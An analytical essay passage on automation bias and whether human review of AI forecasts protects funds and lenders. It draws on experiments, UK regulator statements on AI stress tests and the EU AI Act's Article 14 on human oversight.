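The 50% cut-off beat the full estimate by four points, with a plausible range of about one to seven. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with it. The other two cut-offs did no better than having no AI, so simplifying advice is not enough on its own to improve decisions.

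The specialists' own readings added no information about repayment beyond the AI's estimate. Someone who approved every loan with an estimate above 50%, and no others, would have been right 82% of the time. The simpler signal therefore helped because people followed the AI more, not because they got better at finding its errors. Following the tool more could backfire for the risk officer in a crash, when the forecasts get worse. Showing her only "below the limit" would also hide whether the forecast loss is $2 million or $9.9 million, and a figure that looks too low for the day's news may be her first clue that the data are old.

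Coarser signals don't always help, even in calm conditions. Dreyfuss and Hoong cite a study by Agarwal and others in which coarser signals did not help people recruited online to check facts. The loan specialists had no time limit, so it remains unknown how a deadline would change the effect of a simple signal. The signal might help more because it is quick to read, or it might do more harm because people stop looking at anything else.

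The coarsest signal a tool can give is to offer no advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* proposes that weighing advice is tiring and that the burden builds up over repeated decisions. A tool that sometimes withholds advice could reduce this burden, but how much would depend on how expert people think they are in finance.

### Warnings and finer detail

A fund could instead warn officers about errors and show them more detail. *Check the box!* tested both with 93 people, mostly students, who chose the best five of ten job applicants for each of two posts. Their dashboard overrated two applicants for each post and underrated one, because it did not recognise an academic title. Some participants read a warning that such systems make errors, and others read that they were responsible for the decision and would have to justify it. Half saw a single matching score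 for each applicant, and the rest saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

The error warning led people to check more, but not to choose better.

| | No warning | Error warning |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first post | 8.3 | 15.2 |
| Time on interview transcripts, second post | 15 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Correct choices out of five, first post | 4.10 | 4.39 |
| Correct choices out of five, second post | 4.46 | 4.39 |
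| Rating of own decisions, out of five | 3.72 | 4.26 |

The differences in correct choices could easily be due to chance. For the second post, the warning clearly increased checking only of the transcripts of applicants' chatbot interviews, but the planted errors were visible only on the pages about applicants' backgrounds. People who were warned were also more satisfied with their decisions. A warning that says where errors tend to occur, such as "check the date of the prices", might work better than a general one.

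Telling people they were responsible had no clear effect on checking or choices. The separate ratings didn't improve choices either, although the paper's abstract recommends less aggregated data as a way to improve decisions. All the groups averaged more than four correct choices out of five, so the task was probably too easy to reveal a modest benefit. Everyone had the same ten-minute limit for each post, so the experiment can't show whether a warning still makes people check when they have less time.

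## Human review as a safeguard in finance and law

Whichever version of the tool a fund chooses, it will probably tell its clients and regulators that a risk officer reviews each forecast before anyone trades on it. Human review means a person examines an AI's advice and can change or reject it before it takes effect. People in finance often call this a "human in the loop". The phrase also covers an officer who approves every forecast without reading it, so it is a poor guide to how much protection the review provides.

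### Four premises

The officer's review protects the fund from bad forecasts only if four premises are true:

1. She can notice that a forecast is wrong.
2. She has the time and information to check it.
3. She has the authority to overrule it.
4. She does overrule it when a mistake would be costly.

The last column of the table lists evidence that a fund is likely to have already, none of which establishes the premise.

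| Premise | What a test should measure | Evidence that is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Share of planted errors she flags, and share of good forecasts she flags by mistake | Her own account of how carefully she checks |
| Time and information | How long a full check takes, how long she has on a busy day, and which screens she opens | A policy that tells her to check |
| Authority | How often she thinks a forecast is wrong but follows it anyway | A job description |
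| Acting when it matters | Share of the costliest errors she overrules under pressure | The total number of overrides |

Errors in AI output are hard to notice partly because a bad answer can look as confident as a good one. *Its Still Not Magic* (2026), a report from the IFoA, the British actuaries' professional body, warns that AI outputs can be "useful, confident, and wrong at the same time".

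The second premise may not hold even in calm markets. The Bank of England and the FCA survey financial firms about AI every two years, most recently for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), only 24% of firms claim a deep understanding of the AI systems they buy from outside suppliers, and 81% rely mainly on the suppliers' assurances. Only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and they were describing themselves. An officer doesn't need to understand the whole model to catch an old price, but someone at the fund has to know which prices the model uses and put the date of those prices on her screen.

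An officer may have formal authority to override a forecast but be unable or reluctant to use it. If she has three minutes to decide, she can't override a forecast when that requires a signature from a manager who takes ten minutes to answer the phone. She may also hesitate because a colleague lost a bonus after overruling a forecast that turned out to be right. A tester can detect this problem by asking officers, just before they decide, whether they believe the forecast. More training in spotting errors won't help those who say no but follow it anyway. The tester should ask only some officers, because the question itself can make them doubt the forecast.

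The officer has to get through all four steps to stop a wrong forecast, so modest losses at each step add up. In this invented example, each percentage is a share of the wrong forecasts that survived the step before:

| | Calm market | Falling market |
|---|---|---|
| She suspects the error | 60% | 45% |
| She has time to confirm it | 80% | 50% |
| She is free to overrule it | 90% | 90% |
| She does so before the deadline | 90% | 80% |
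| **Wrong forecasts stopped** | **39%** | **16%** |

None of the calm figures looks alarming alone, yet more than six in ten wrong forecasts get through.

Review can also introduce mistakes, because the officer will sometimes overrule a good forecast. Suppose the tool is right on 980 of 1,000 calm mornings. The officer stops about eight of its 20 errors, but if she wrongly overrules just 3% of the good forecasts, she adds 29 mistakes. Her review then makes the fund's decisions less accurate, and is worthwhile only if a wrong forecast costs nearly four times as much as a needless override. That may well be the case where a missed loss could ruin the fund, but the fund can't know without measuring both kinds of mistake.

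### What the British authorities test

In January 2026, the Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises Britain's financial regulators, recommended AI-specific stress tests to the Bank of England and the FCA in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). According to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*, the tests were meant to prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems. The committee also wanted the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how well senior managers need to understand the AI they oversee. People can also cause a market shock without automated trading if they all accept the same bad forecast.

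The Bank agreed that stress tests are useful but rejected the committee's charge that it was taking a "wait and see" approach. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter she wrote on 1 April as the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, describes three kinds of work:

- **Economic scenarios.** The Bank is analysing what AI investment and adoption could do to the economy and to markets, and will use the results in its stress tests. These calculate losses and don't observe anyone's decisions.
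- **Cyber and operational exercises.** The Bank is adding AI scenarios to its tests of how firms cope with attacks and breakdowns. Staff do have to respond in such exercises, but to a disruption they know about, whereas a bad forecast may look normal.
- **Simulated trading.** With foreign counterparts, the Bank is studying when AI agents, programs that act on their own, would all trade in the same direction and make a crisis worse. The traders in these simulations are software.

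None of these, as Breeden describes them, measures how staff respond to AI advice. They address other serious risks, and a test of officers could not replace them because it would not show how thousands of trading programs affect one another.

The letter also lists topics that the Bank's supervisors raised with chief risk officers in October 2025, including how to explain a model, validate it independently and monitor it in use. A firm could do all of this well without learning whether its officer catches the model's mistakes. Explanation is the topic most relevant to the officer's work, but in the FCA's credit experiment some kinds of explanation made faulty logic harder to challenge.

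Later plans don't fill the gap. In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank was considering turmoil caused by AI as one option for its next system-wide scenario, but had not decided. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes firmer plans from November. The Bank's 2027 cyber and operational stress test will include a scenario about the most capable AI models and examine how firms respond to disruption and restore their services. A separate exercise in December 2026 was to test how the authorities coordinate during simultaneous incidents. The 2027 test has no results yet, and neither plan mentions giving staff AI advice.

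The Bank could adapt its system-wide exercises, in which firms report over several rounds what they would do in a crisis as they learn what others are doing. It could randomly give some firms an accurate forecast, others a flawed one and the rest none, to see whether many firms make the same mistake at once. A single fund cannot find this out by testing its own staff. However, a firm's considered reply may differ from what one officer would do with three minutes to decide.

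The FCA's AI Live Testing scheme is another possible setting. A firm already trying out a tool with the regulator's involvement could also test how the tool affects its users' judgement under stress. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice, partly from this scheme.

### Approving each action or answering for the result

In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June 2026, Breeden (2026) said that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind and that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic". She suggested that regulators may need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called this a potential shift, as the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

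Breeden's point is mainly about the second premise. If an agent makes 10,000 payments a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking them all takes 83 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people. But her remark is about reviewing every action an agent takes. It does not imply that a risk officer cannot review one forecast before a $10 million decision.

Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*, reported in February that firms had told the Bank of England they thought their usual controls were under strain. The firms know their own workloads, but they would also save money if regulators required fewer reviewers, so their opinion is a poor substitute for measurement.

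One alternative is to hold someone responsible for the system as a whole. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank and the international Financial Stability Board consider overall accountability more important than a human in the loop. According to 华尔街见闻's *英国央行官员称AI模型犹如会说谎的青少年，智能体兴起或引发市场崩盘*, Breeden similarly said, when taking questions after her speech, that a human must be responsible for the model.

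Accountability gives that person a reason to buy a better tool, set limits on it and test its users, but it doesn't catch a bad forecast on the morning it appears. It can also be unfair if the fund blames an officer for errors she had no realistic chance of noticing. The measurements for the first two premises would show whether she had that chance.

Breeden also raised the possibility of a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI caused a meltdown. An automatic switch would need no reviewer, but if a person had to press it, all four premises would apply again. The stakes would be far higher, and the person would have had very little practice, a problem Bainbridge warned about in control rooms.

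### The case for keeping people in important decisions

Six days before Breeden spoke, the FCA's chief executive argued for human oversight in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026), and the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) quotes the relevant passage. Rathi expected investors to be wary of delegating important decisions to systems they don't understand. He wanted accountability for regulated activities to remain clear, and systems designed with "the right human oversight" so that consumers have the confidence to use them. Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services* quotes a similar description of the Bank's approach as "a copilot, not an autopilot".

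Rathi's reasons concern trust and responsibility. They could hold even if reviewers caught few errors, so they aren't evidence that review prevents losses. If customers feel safer because a person approves each decision, but that person approves nearly everything, the customers' confidence is misplaced.

A stronger argument for human review is that people sometimes know things the tool doesn't. The Chinese loan officers' advantage over their AI came partly from such knowledge, but it shrank when they were busy. This supports keeping people in these decisions but also limiting how many each person handles.

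Human judgement might also stop every fund from trading the same way, if officers judge for themselves. Suppose 100 officers, each at a different fund, face a case in which the right decision is to hold. Without a forecast 25 sell, but 70 sell when they all see the same faulty forecast. Every fund can truthfully report that a person approved its trade, but 45 more funds are selling into a falling market. A tester can measure this effect by comparing how alike officers' decisions are with and without the tool.

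Breeden was talking about all agent actions and Rathi only about important decisions, so they disagree less than it first appears. In practice, firms are still cautious. According to 凤凰网's report on the survey, 80% of firms use AI agents, but only 2% grant them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expect agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

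An AI system with little autonomy can still strongly influence decisions. Breeden described research as one of the lower-risk tasks for which trading firms now use autonomous AI, but research becomes advice once a trader acts on it. If an agent overlooks a company's coming default and the trader trusts its summary, the trader makes the decision but the agent has largely determined it. Randomising the content of the research would reveal this influence, whereas counting the systems that can trade without approval would not.

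### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include judging whether a person is creditworthy and pricing their life or health insurance. Forecasting losses on a bond portfolio is not on the list, so the article would probably not cover the risk officer's tool.

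Under its fourth paragraph, the people who oversee a system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
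- intervene or stop the system safely.

These duties correspond fairly well to the first and third premises. Article 14 doesn't mention how much time the person overseeing the system has. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and a court or regulator might count sufficient time as part of that support.

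The duty about automation bias is the weakest because it requires only that people be able to stay aware of the bias. The pilots who shut down an engine knew that a fire message alone was not enough evidence, and Skitka's students still followed many wrong directives after being explicitly taught about the bias. A provider could therefore supply a training slide about automation bias and have little effect on decisions.

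Article 14 also does not specify how to prove that oversight is effective. It sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and does not mention planted errors, a control group or testing under pressure. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, but does not require these to include the accuracy of the person using the system. A provider could measure this voluntarily, and the results would be much better evidence of effective oversight than a description of the override button.

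Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 14 would apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The 2024 version doesn't include later changes, so lenders should check the current consolidated text of the Act for their deadline.

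### Rules that involve real users

According to an article on Mondaq, international audit guidance from 2021 covers ways for auditors to address automation bias, or over-reliance on automated tools. Such advice is useful, but it doesn't require anyone to measure whether auditors follow it.

Medical device regulators go further. In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that manufacturers have representative users carry out critical tasks with the finished design under realistic conditions. It suggests at least 15 people from each group of users. The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows manufacturers what the regulator expects.

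Fifteen people are enough to expose a confusing screen. If a quarter of users would misread it, the chance that at least one of the 15 does so is

$$1 - 0.75^{15} \approx 99\%$$

If only one user in 50 would make the mistake, the chance falls to 26%. A test this small also has far too few participants to show whether stress makes people accept more wrong advice.

The FDA has separate guidance on studies in which clinicians read medical images with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The Bank's published plans don't include this kind of comparison between the user alone and the user with the tool. Finance could adopt the design with few changes. A vendor would have risk officers work through past market days with and without its forecasts, then repeat the comparison with a three-minute deadline.
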